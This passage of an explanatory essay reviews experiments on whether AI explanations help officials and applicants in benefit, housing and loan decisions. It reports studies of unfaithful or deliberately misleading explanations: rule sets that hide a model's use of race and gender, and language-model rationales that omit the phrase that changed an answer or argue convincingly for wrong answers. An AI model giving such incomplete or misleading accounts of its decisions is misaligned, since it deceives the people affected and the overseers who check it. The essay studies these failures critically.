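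In the experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who saw explanations relied on the software more, and most of the increase came from cases where the software was wrong. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations produced small improvements in appropriate reliance, of 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but it found no evidence that participants had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

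Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the software to reach a different result, such as a loan applicant having a smaller debt, have had more success. Cau (2025) compared them with lists of influential facts in an online loan-approval task, which had 288 participants according to *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), an announcement by the research group CG3HCI. Only the counterfactuals improved accuracy, although participants found them harder to understand. The reported benefit came from people relying more on the software when it was right, which is useful but does not show that they caught more of its errors.

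### Pooling the experiments

Meta-analyses combine many experiments to estimate an average effect. Two of them compare people who have AI help with people working alone, and with either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. They express the difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older predictive software. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI.

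| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 also measured the AI alone |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Explanations | No significant difference | Larger gains over people alone |

On average, people do better with AI than without it, but the combination does worse than the better of the two alone. The 2024 analysis found that the combination outperformed both when people were better than the software (g = 0.46), but did worse than the software alone when the software was better (g = −0.54).

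In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, software was 73 per cent accurate both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the software. On reviews, they were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent with the software, four points below the software's own score. The likely reason is that people who know a subject are also better at noticing when the software is wrong. If so, training officials in how households live may help them correct more of the software's errors than redesigning the screen would.

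The apparent reversal on explanations in the 2026 analysis is tentative. The analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but this may come from people simply following good software more often. It compared experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and these may differ in many other ways. Its authors call the finding exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the authors checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

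A more direct test compares people who see a recommendation with people who see the same kind of recommendation plus an explanation. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis of explainable AI (XAI), found that explanations added only a small gain. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference on average, which is a reason for caution about the results for counterfactuals. Even if the average gain is small, explanations could still help a lot on the few tasks where people can verify the answer, and the law test may be one of them.

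### From the laboratory to the benefit office

Most of this evidence comes from people who do not do the job. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other participants, so experiments on them may understate the benefit to professionals. The analysis also excluded rule-based aids and simple predictive models, which many benefit offices use.

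An hour-long experiment cannot show how using the same software every day affects someone. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They split a tool's total effect into its effect at first use and the effect of getting used to it. If a tool raises accuracy by five points on the first day, but staff later lose eight points because they have stopped reading the files, a short trial would measure only the five-point gain, even though the tool has made decisions three points worse overall.

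Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some staff always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it on randomly chosen dates. The performance of those who stop would show whether staff have lost the ability to work without it. A benefit office could test explanations the same way, by switching them on and off for different teams over several months.

The biggest obstacle is that an office often never learns the right answer. An official can verify some answers, such as whether a claimant worked 24 hours a week, which payroll records show. An explanation that gives the rule, the figure and its source lets her check such an answer quickly, as with the path through the maze. But whether a jobseeker will find work within six months is a forecast, and no explanation can confirm it on the day of the decision. Even after six months, the outcome may not show whether the forecast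 was right, because the decision affects what help the person gets, as in Poland. A family refused cash may move away, and nobody returns to find out how poor it was.

Appropriate reliance is harder to judge when outcomes are uncertain. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants with identical files. The software recommends both loans and a bank officer approves them, but only one borrower repays. If appropriate reliance means accepting advice only when it turns out to be right, the officer acted well in one case and badly in the other, although she did the same thing in both. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether she relied on whichever was more likely to be right, herself or the software, given what anyone could have known at the time. This standard is fairer to officials, but it requires a record of how often the official and the software have each been right on similar cases.

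Offices could build such a record by rechecking a random sample of cases, as in the repeat interviews suggested for Poland's job centres. The Colorado child-protection trial used hospital visits instead, which few benefit offices could do. The sample has to be large because error recovery can be measured only in cases where the recommendation was wrong. If 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong, 500 files will contain about 50 errors. If an official fixed half of them, the estimated error recovery would be 50 per cent, with a margin of about 14 points either way. If only 2 per cent are wrong, the office would need about 2,500 files for the same precision.

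Even without these figures, the official with forty files to clear could use an explanation that pointed her to the grown son, because she can phone the family and check. She could not check from her desk whether the deduction for the district was justified, even if the explanation on her screen was clear.

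## Experiments on explanations as justification

An explanation that an official cannot check may still make her more comfortable rejecting a family, and make the rejection easier to defend later. Critics, including the EDPS, often express this worry by saying that explanations "legitimise" decisions. The word can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| What "legitimise" could mean | Evidence that would show it |
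|---|---|
| Raising confidence without accuracy | People feel surer with an explanation but decide no better, and an empty explanation works about as well as a real one |
| Making a biased decision look fair | People rate the same biased recommendations as fairer, or override fewer of them, when only the explanation changes |
| Supplying reasons for a decision already made | The decision stays the same, but the reviewer's stated reasons now come from the explanation |
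| Letting an institution show that it was careful | Outsiders judge the same mistake more leniently because explanations were available, even if nobody read them |

In the invented case, the official might feel surer of the rejection after reading about the motorbike and the brick walls. That list might also distract her from the deduction for the district, which could be unfair to everyone who lives there. She might copy the list into the file as her reason, although she rejected the family because the score was below 50. And the agency might assure a donor that its staff see reasons for every rejection. Any of these could happen without the others, and they do harm only when the decision, or the care taken over it, does not deserve the support that the explanation gives it.

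Experiments give the most support to the claim about biased decisions and have barely tested the one about institutions.

### Empty reasons

The idea that a reason can persuade people without giving them any information is much older than explainable software. In a 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first with five pages. About 60 per cent agreed when she gave no reason, and 94 per cent agreed when she said she was in a rush. When she said "because I have to make copies", which added no information, 93 per cent agreed. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) recounts that the empty reason stopped working when the stakes were higher, while the real one still helped.

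Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with a diet app. Thirty people chose meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as that the recommendation was best "since it was calculated by the algorithm". Typical ratings were higher with either kind of explanation on nearly all the questions about trust. Nobody without an explanation chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. With groups of ten, a split as uneven as none against four would happen by chance about 9 per cent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the explanations affected people's choices.

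Other early results point the opposite way. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised people's reported trust, and they lowered it for the most accurate system. People also distrusted a system that was nearly always wrong, whatever explanation came with it. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Explanations probably have to seem sensible to people in order to reassure them.

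In Cohen and colleagues' more recent puzzle experiment, confidence also rose while accuracy stayed flat. Experience may not protect people either. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on research in which 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals may have made worse decisions when given advice with reasons than when given only a recommendation.

So explanations can raise confidence without raising accuracy, but they do not do so reliably. The copier study does not show that high stakes protect benefit decisions from weak reasons, because the higher stakes in that study fell on the person judging the reason. In a benefit office they fall on the family, while the official can accept a weak reason with one click.

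### The same bias with different reasons

To test whether an explanation makes bias look fair, an experimenter has to keep the bias constant and change only the explanation. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, did this with 600 people, who read short online biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same 14 biographies with the same recommendations. Eight recommendations were correct, and the other six followed gender stereotypes, labelling three women professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

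One group saw no explanation. For the others, the screen highlighted the words that had most influenced the software. The researchers had trained two models that agreed about all 14 people, but one relied on job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other relied on words linked to gender, such as pronouns and "husband".

People who saw job-related words rated the fairness of the software's procedures at 3.53 out of 5, compared with 2.54 among those who saw gendered words. Those who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52 per cent of the recommendations, and those who gave the highest overrode 31 per cent. But a low opinion of the software led people to override both right and wrong recommendations. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups, ranging from 57 to 59 per cent.

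The explanations affected how the mistakes were split between women and men. Without explanations, participants mistook 41 per cent of the women professors for teachers, compared with 22 per cent of the men. Explanations based on gendered words cut that gap from about 19 percentage points to 10, because participants made fewer of these mistakes about women and more about men. Explanations based on job-related words widened the gap.

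The participants were rating the software's procedures, and they could reasonably judge a model that looks for "faculty" to have a better procedure than one that looks for "husband". But anyone who took the better procedure as a sign of fairer results would have been wrong, because the results were identical. The researchers did not ask the group without explanations about fairness, so it is unclear whether job-related words made the software look better than it would have with no explanation or gendered words made it look worse.

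Those explanations were faithful to the models, but two other papers deal with explanations designed to mislead. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines its title term as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested the effect of misleading explanations on 41 law students, who were asked whether they would trust a model enough to use it in bail decisions. The model used race and gender, which the students had earlier picked as the facts it should most avoid.

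Only 9 per cent of the students who saw the model itself trusted it, compared with 88 per cent of those who saw a set of rules that left out race and gender and instead featured earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The rules still matched the model's answers in 98 per cent of cases. Each group had only about ten people, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance.

Rules can imitate a model this closely because facts about people are correlated. Suppose every home in district 14 has piped water and no home elsewhere does. The explanation "piped water: minus nine points" would then match the model's real deduction for living in the district in every case, and piped water would seem a sensible measure of comfort. An auditor who compared only the scores would find nothing wrong with the explanation.

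A statement of good intentions can have a similar effect. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020), which draws on a field experiment with a technology firm and several online experiments, found that people considered explanations of an algorithm's purpose fair even when the algorithm pursued a fair goal by unfair means. A letter telling families that the formula is meant to reach the neediest households could reassure them without revealing anything about the district.

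### When the biased fact looks harmless

Most people know why gender should not count against a loan applicant, but they may not recognise a proxy, which is a fact that stands in for a trait the model does not use, as a postcode can stand in for race. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared direct gender bias with bias through a proxy. The 350 participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. Some saw each applicant's gender, and others saw the applicant's university, which for some women was a women's college. The researchers had added these details to real loan records and linked being a woman to late repayment so that the model would learn the bias. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time.

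The explanation was a chart of how much each fact had counted for or against the applicant. People who saw gender on the chart were more likely to realise that the model was unfair than people who had no chart, but seeing a women's college on the chart made no such difference. Both groups with a chart approved fewer women than people without one, so noticing the bias did not stop people from following it.

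The charts also raised measured accuracy, but the researchers had built the link between gender and late repayment into the data, so following the bias counted as being accurate. An agency could likewise mistake bias for accuracy if it tested explanations against past decisions that were already biased.

Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the model approved women at only about 65 per cent of the rate for men, below the 80 per cent that American anti-discrimination law treats as a warning sign. They also told some participants which colleges had mostly women students. With both the charts and this information, participants who saw applicants' universities recognised the unfairness more often and approved more women. Their approvals were still not significantly more equal than those of participants who had received neither, so the information seems mostly to have undone the effect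 of the charts.

The official in the invented case would face the same difficulty even with a perfectly faithful explanation. She could not tell from "District code 14: minus nine points" that most displaced families live in district 14. Someone would first have to compare rejections between groups, as a system audit does, and then tell the staff what the code stands for.

### Arguments for an answer chosen in advance

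The reasons given by participants in Goyal and colleagues' study suggest how an explanation can supply a justification. Without charts, some people relied on their own view of a college, and one remarked that a mixed college was not particularly prestigious. With charts, people called mixed colleges good and wrote of applicants from women's colleges, "The applicant didn't go to a good college." The charts showed only how the model weighted the college, but people turned that weight into an opinion about the college's quality.

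A language model can write reasons like these for almost any answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue for and against answers to 100 everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings for the half of the questions about social situations.

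| Arguments that people read | Right answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |

An argument in favour of an answer made it seem more plausible if it was wrong, but less plausible if it was right. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious fact is plausible, readers infer that it is only plausible. The difference in plausibility between right and wrong answers shrank whichever arguments people read, even when they read both sides. It also shrank for the other 50 questions.

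The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so the comparison is not between randomly assigned groups. The researchers had picked GPT-4o because people found its arguments more convincing than those of three other models. In roughly half the cases, an argument in favour left the average rating unchanged. Still, GPT-4o had to defend an answer that somebody else had chosen, and an agency would create the same situation if it asked a language model to explain a rejection its software had already made.

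Neither study recorded what people based their decisions on before they saw any reasons, so the evidence for this meaning of "legitimise" is only suggestive. In a direct test, officials would decide from the score alone, then half would read a rationale, and all would write down their reasons. If both halves kept the same decisions but only the half that read the rationale wrote about motorbikes, the rationale would have supplied only a justification.

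### People who would rather not know

An explanation can expose bias only if someone looks at it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested whether people want to see an explanation when they might not like what it shows. Online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and made decisions about real $10,000 loans. Each saw two unemployed borrowers, one of whom the software rated low-risk and the other high-risk. Some participants earned a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others earned a dollar if the borrower repaid.

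About 80 per cent of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. People whose bonus depended on repayment were keener than the others to see the scores but more likely to skip the explanation, by 8.8 percentage points according to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the study. That difference almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender, so these participants seem to have been avoiding learning that the profitable choice was also discriminatory, not just saving themselves some reading.

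When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk score, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Altiorem also reports this as a 40.6 per cent increase, which implies a rise from about 18 to 26 per cent. Most participants who learned of the bias still did not choose equal treatment.

An agency could get even fewer overrides by choosing what to reveal. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), the study's preregistered plan, describes three versions of the explanation. The first was a vague account of how the software worked, the second added the financial reasons for the score, and the third also added race and gender. A lender that showed only the financial reasons would be telling the truth but leaving out race and gender, the information that made people change their decisions.

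The participants were not professional lenders, and a dollar is a small incentive. Officials can have stronger reasons to avoid finding out whether a recommendation is unfair. An official with forty files to clear gains nothing from discovering that it is, particularly if she must then justify an override.

People may also skip explanations because they misjudge how useful they are. In a second experiment, which did not involve fairness, participants predicted whether a borrower had repaid a loan that the software rated high-risk. They could buy an explanation of whether a two-year gap in employment had caused the rating. Chan then told them for free that the borrower had studied full-time for a professional certificate during those two years. This made the explanation more valuable, because a rating based on the gap would now be a poor guide to repayment. But the amount participants would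 pay for it fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose, by 23.7 per cent, only when a short tutorial explained this reasoning.

The front-desk note puts the official in a similar position. Once she knows that the son has moved out, she needs to know whether the formula counted his earnings, but she may feel that the note has told her enough. Chan's tutorial suggests that training could correct this by teaching staff to open the explanation when they have information that the software lacks.

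### Looking careful to outsiders

Chan also let participants pay a small sum to reduce the bonus of someone else who had profited from following a biased recommendation. The average penalty was 13.3 per cent of that person's earnings, and penalties were 51 per cent higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender affected the score. People judging someone else's decision evidently care about how it was made as well as about the result.

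This gives an agency a reason to look informed. The Harvard Business School AI Institute warns that organisations could formally offer explanations but not use them in practice. Families and donors would rarely know, because they do not see which screens an official opened.

None of these experiments tested whether unused explanations protect an institution from blame. A new experiment could test this by describing the same wrongful rejection to three groups of people. In one version the official would have no explanations, in another she would ignore them, and in the third she would read them. If people blamed the agency less when she ignored explanations than when there were none, merely having them would be enough to protect it. Chan's penalties suggest that people would instead be harsher if they were told that she had ignored them. An agency could provide that information by logging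 whether staff open explanations, although a log would not prove that staff had thought about them.

### The case for giving reasons anyway

The same experiments also give a good reason to provide explanations. When Lakkaraju and Bastani's students saw rules that openly included race and gender, only 10 per cent trusted the model. Of six other students who could ask for different explanations of the model, only one trusted it. In Schoeffer and colleagues' study, the words that revealed the use of gender also produced the smallest gap between men and women. Goyal and colleagues found that people made more equal decisions than the model alone in every condition, with or without a chart. If an agency removed explanations because they can mislead, some people would lose the chance to see and resist an obvious bias.

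Reasons can also help people outside the office. The Swedish social insurance letter gave its reader a figure to dispute, and Panoptykon could criticise Poland's scoring rules in detail only after obtaining them. Even a misleading reason can be useful later, because an analyst can test it against the formula. The family and their lawyer have much less to dispute or test when they are given only a score.

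This argument depends on the reasons being specific enough to test and on somebody outside the agency receiving them. An empty sentence about what the algorithm has calculated meets neither condition if it appears only on the official's screen. A list of respectable facts that omits the one that decided the case also fails. The invented family would gain almost nothing by proving that they had sold the motorbike, because it barely affects the score. They would do better to challenge the nine-point deduction for their district, but they can do that only if the agency tells them about it.

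## Reasons written by language models: combining them and having experts review them

A language model can write a specific reason for every rejection in seconds, which gives families and their lawyers something to dispute. But the same model may give a different reason, or a different decision, if someone runs it again. Researchers working on homelessness services in St. Louis measured how much the decisions can vary.

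### Ranking households for housing

Many American communities use a points questionnaire to decide which homeless households get scarce housing first. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this ranking. They had questionnaire answers from 1,584 single adults, families and young people. To keep the data confidential, they ran two small models, Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on their own computers.

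The software showed a model two households at a time and asked which one should get transitional housing, a longer and more intensive programme than emergency shelter. It did this for about 40 per cent of the possible pairs. A ranking method then combined the answers into one list, giving a household most credit for being chosen over others that were often chosen. The researchers ran the process twice with each model. The table gives the correlation between each model's two lists, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

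| | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The lists also barely correlated with the questionnaire scores (−0.20 to 0.22). That doesn't prove the models wrong, because critics consider the questionnaire biased and too simple. The disagreement between runs is harder to justify, since nothing about the households had changed.

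The researchers used a regression to estimate which answers had most influenced each list, rather than asking the models for reasons. For families, Llama's first list depended most on whether the family was moving between other people's sofas, and its second on whether they slept in a car. In the first list, sleeping in a car had counted slightly in the opposite direction. Some of this change is probably noise, because the influences a regression finds will be unstable if the list itself is.

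A follow-up on the same households produced much steadier lists. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) used three small models, including the same Llama model. The new instructions defined vulnerability as the likelihood of needing homeless services again within two years, allowed ties and asked for a short justification. Two runs of the same model put only about 3 to 8 per cent of pairs of households in opposite orders. The paper does not separate the effects of these changes, although the researchers found that asking for a brief explanation made the answers more consistent. The 2025 result is therefore a warning about careless set-ups, not evidence that language models always rank people erratically.

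Steady lists can still rest on contradictory judgements. A model may rate household A as more vulnerable than B, B as more vulnerable than C, and C as more vulnerable than A. No list can respect all three judgements, so each household's place depends partly on how the ranking method breaks the circle. The follow-up measured this with a coefficient of consistency:

ζ = 1 − (number of circles ÷ largest possible number of circles)

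In a long list, at most about a quarter of all groups of three can be circular, so ζ is roughly 1 − 4r, where r is the share that are. The models' ζ scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, so about 2 to 5 per cent of groups were circular. Qwen gave the steadiest lists but usually had the most circular groups, while Llama had the fewest. An agency that tested only for steadiness or only for circularity could easily choose the wrong model for its purpose.

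Pokharel and colleagues recommend first comparing every pair in a sample of about 30 households, which takes 435 comparisons. Collecting more comparisons will not fix the circles if there are many, but it should help if there are few and the lists still vary. Neither measure would detect a model that was consistently biased. Pokharel and colleagues also did not test whether the steadier lists put the right households first.

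### Combining five rationales

A caseworker who reads one rationale sees none of this variation. The rationale may be clear, accurate and specific even if the next run would have recommended the opposite. In the follow-up, a model occasionally chose one household while its explanation argued for the other. The researchers used another model to extract a final decision from such answers. If an office did the same and displayed only the extracted decision, caseworkers would not see the contradiction, which is a useful warning.

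An aggregated rationale, which combines the reasons from several runs, can reveal some of the variation. An office could build one in four steps:

1. Run the model several times on the same file, in separate conversations and with the facts in a different order, because order can affect the answer.
2. Match reasons that mean the same thing, and record whether each counts for or against the applicant.
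3. Count how many runs gave each reason.
4. Keep the minority reasons and recommendations where the reviewer can see them.

Suppose a mother and her two children have been sleeping in their car, and an office asks a language model five times whether they should have priority for housing.

| Run | Recommendation | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Priority | They sleep in a car; the children are under six |
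| 2 | Priority | The family lives in a vehicle; the children are very young |
| 3 | Priority | The car is their only home; they have been evicted twice |
| 4 | Priority | They live in a car; the children are small; a violent ex-partner has found them twice |
| 5 | No priority | They have been in the car for only three weeks; the mother earns a wage |

All five runs mention the car, but in run 5 the short time spent in it is given as a reason against priority. A program that matched only the word "car" would wrongly count all five runs as giving the same reason for priority.

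| Method | Reasons kept |
|---|---|
| Union: any run gave it | All six: car, young children, evictions, ex-partner, only three weeks, wage |
| Majority: at least three runs gave it | Car (four runs), young children (three) |
| Intersection: every run gave it | None |

Now suppose that the file records no evictions, but a note on page six describes the ex-partner's visits. The model has then invented the evictions, while the visits are the most urgent fact in the case. Each reason appeared in only one run, so the union includes them both, while a majority rule drops them. Counting runs cannot distinguish the two, but a caseworker can by opening the file. The most useful display would therefore put the two majority reasons first, then list the others with page references and a note that one run recommended no priority.

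Some evidence on this choice comes from a different task. In *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification*, Tsukamoto and Li used 19,229 social media posts, in each of which three people had highlighted words as reasons for calling the post hateful, offensive or normal. They combined the highlights by union, intersection or majority and trained a classifier on the result. With the union, the classifier's own highlights matched people's best, but its accuracy was 67.6 per cent, compared with 68.5 for the intersection and 68.4 for the majority. These differences in accuracy are small and come from single training runs. The study also combined human highlights to train a model, whereas a caseworker needs reasons to check.

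### Five runs are not five opinions

If four runs out of five favour priority, it is tempting to treat them as four colleagues who agree. But runs of the same model share its training and read the same file, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each run's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two runs have correlation r. The average of n runs then has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

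An average of m independent opinions would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that n runs are worth:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Error correlation r | Worth of 5 runs | Worth of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

However many runs an office uses, together they count as no more than 1 ÷ r independent opinions. This can make a majority vote much less accurate. If each run is wrong 20 per cent of the time, a majority of five is wrong about 6 per cent of the time when the errors are independent, but 20 per cent of the time when the runs always go wrong together.

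An office would have to estimate r from cases where someone had established the correct answer, by checking how often runs were wrong about the same cases. It could not estimate r from how often runs agree, because they also agree when they are right.

Using different models should lower r, though perhaps not by much. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) had four small general-purpose models classify reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon. On the Cameroonian reports, all four mistook battles between armed groups for attacks on civilians more often than the reverse, although the difference was borderline for one model (p = 0.051). A vote among models that share a bias could easily reproduce it. If an official reads the file before seeing any recommendation, their errors are likely to be more independent than those of a sixth run.

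### What makes a set of reasons coherent

Matching and counting show which reasons recur, but not whether they fit together. Paul Thagard proposed principles for judging this in *Explanatory Coherence* (1989). A hypothesis coheres with the facts it explains, and hypotheses that explain a fact together cohere with each other. This coherence is weaker when the explanation needs more assumptions. Similar explanations of similar facts support one another, while contradictory claims count against one another. Observations start with some credibility of their own, and people should accept a claim according to how well it fits with everything else. Thagard also wrote a program that represents these relations as a network of positive and negative links and adjusts each claim's level of acceptance until the levels stop changing.

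In the invented case of the family who scored 48, a steady income would explain the motorbike, the brick walls and the phone credit with a single assumption. A rival hypothesis, that the grown son paid for these things before he moved out, explains the same facts and also fits the front-desk note. If the note is missing from the model's input, the first hypothesis looks simpler and at least as coherent. Coherence therefore depends on which evidence the model was given, and a rationale that fits an incomplete file perfectly can still be wrong.

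Truth, faithfulness and usefulness each need a different check from coherence.

| Property | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Compare the reasons with one another and with everything known about the case |
| Truth | Compare each stated fact with the records, or ask the family |
| Faithfulness | Change the cited facts, rerun the system and see whether its output changes |
| Usefulness | Test whether reviewers decide better with the rationale, or whether applicants can act on it |

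A reviewer can test how much a rationale's coherence supports its decision by asking the model, in a new conversation, to argue for the opposite decision from the same file. The model might write that the family should get cash because the father needs the motorbike to reach casual work, the brick house belongs to a relative, and the phone credit is spent on calls to employers. If the file supports those statements, and a colleague who has not seen the recommendation finds both rationales equally convincing, the coherence of the first is no reason to reject the family.

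Palta and colleagues found that language models are good at arguing for wrong answers, so a strong opposing case does not prove the original decision wrong. But it does show which facts the official should find out, such as whether the motorbike brings in any money. If the model can build the opposing case only by inventing facts or ignoring records, the original rationale deserves more confidence.

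### Lawyers and aid experts as judges

Experts can judge whether reasons make sense in their field, but studies that use experts tend to be small because their time is expensive. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) studied a classifier that predicts from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. Two techniques, MaRC and ISR, picked out the fragments of text that most affected each prediction. These fragments were extracts from the case, not reasons written by a language model.

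One lawyer chose supporting passages by hand from ten cases, five about fair trials and five about private and family life. A second lawyer then judged three sets of passages for each case, one chosen by the first lawyer, one by ISR and one by MaRC, without seeing the rest of the text. The second lawyer decided whether each set supported a finding of violation and whether it was sufficient to reach one. ISR's passages met neither criterion in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's met neither in seven.

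The fragments were often unreadable, such as "stated that, based" or strings of dates and paragraph numbers. Yet MaRC had done well on tests of faithfulness. Removing its fragments reduced the classifier's confidence much more than removing random ones (0.78 against 0.45 on a normalised scale). An explanation can evidently identify what influenced a system's output and still not help a lawyer. The classifier may also have relied on patterns that no lawyer would accept as reasons.

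Four lawyers developed the guidelines over twelve pilot cases, but only one made the final judgements, so the study cannot show how often lawyers would agree. The researchers also tried language models as substitutes for a second lawyer. The best model's agreement with the lawyer on whether the passages were sufficient had a kappa of 0.40, with a margin of error from 0.05 to 0.71. Nobody tested whether lawyers make better decisions with any of these rationales.

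Aid experts were more positive about a system that writes whole reports. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) covers 13 crises using 1,117 documents. The system groups passages by topic, writes questions about each topic, answers them with citations, and summarises the answers. Five experts, four from the UN children's agency UNICEF and one from the organisation Data Friendly Space, compared its reports with those of two other systems without knowing which system had written which report. The paper reports that three of four experts ranked it first, although five took part in the evaluation.

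The experts rated the new system highly for depth and for combining sources, but none of the three systems did particularly well on reliability. In a separate check of 983 claims, the cited passages fully supported 76.4 per cent and partly supported another 5.9 per cent. At that rate, about five claims in a 20-claim report would lack full support. Readers can at least find those claims by checking the citations, which they cannot do with a summary of an asylum interview that has no page references.

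Three experts also rated the questions the software had written, and on average judged 85 per cent relevant and 76 per cent urgent. Their agreement, adjusted for chance, was 0.60 on relevance and 0.51 on urgency. For yes-or-no ratings, this means they gave the same answer about 80 per cent of the time on relevance and 76 per cent on urgency. The raters overlapped on only 15 questions.

The five experts had also advised on the system's design, and one author works at UNICEF, so a panel with no connection to the project might have been less favourable. The study measured opinions of the reports and the quality of their citations, but it did not test whether aid workers who used the reports sent help to better places or noticed the unsupported claims.

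### Influences that the model leaves out

Experts can judge from reading a rationale whether it is sensible, but not whether it describes what changed the model's answer. In their study of West African conflict, Muki and Owolabi tested whether rationales did so by adding loaded phrases such as "violating human rights" to the reports, changing verbs or swapping the names of armed groups. When an alteration changed the model's classification, they checked whether the model's stated reasoning mentioned it.

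It seldom did. The table shows the results for the four general-purpose models on reports from Cameroon.

| Model | Changed classifications | Reasoning also changed | Reasoning named the altered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 18 | 94.4% | 16.7% |
| Llama | 44 | 97.7% | 18.2% |
| Mistral | 48 | 81.2% | 8.3% |
| Olmo | 68 | 83.8% | 10.3% |

Across all the models, the explanations mentioned the altered words in about 22 of 178 cases. The models usually gave new reasons for the new answer, so an analyst who saw only the second version could not have told that a single phrase had changed the answer.

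These figures come from 20 events and from models far smaller than the best available in 2026. A few of the changed answers followed neutral edits and may have been random. Some of the added phrases could reasonably affect a classification, since an accusation of human rights abuse is relevant to whether civilians were the target. But a model that relied on the accusation should have mentioned it in its reasons. The main text reports no panel of conflict experts for this check, so it does not show whether specialists would have found the reasons convincing.

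Other research is consistent with this. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) briefly reviews studies from 2023 to 2026 that found language models' explanations often leave out influential factors.

An official can test a single rationale much as the analyst tested the family's formula, by deleting a cited fact from a copy of the file and running the model again. She would need to run it several times because its output varies randomly, and the model might use another fact in the file in place of the deleted one.

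### A true reason that gives bad advice

Applicants often read an explanation to find out what they could change. Arunkumar V gives the example of a family applying for American public housing. They have more than $100,000 in assets and own a home they could live in, and either fact alone disqualifies them. An explanation written by a language model, Gemma-4-12B, cited only the assets. The explanation was true and named the correct regulation, but if the family reduced their assets and applied again, the agency would refuse them because of the home.

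The paper calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision. Suppose R₁, R₂ and so on are the smallest sets of facts that are each enough for a refusal, and C is the set of facts in the explanation. Then

the explanation is recourse-valid if C contains at least one fact from every R

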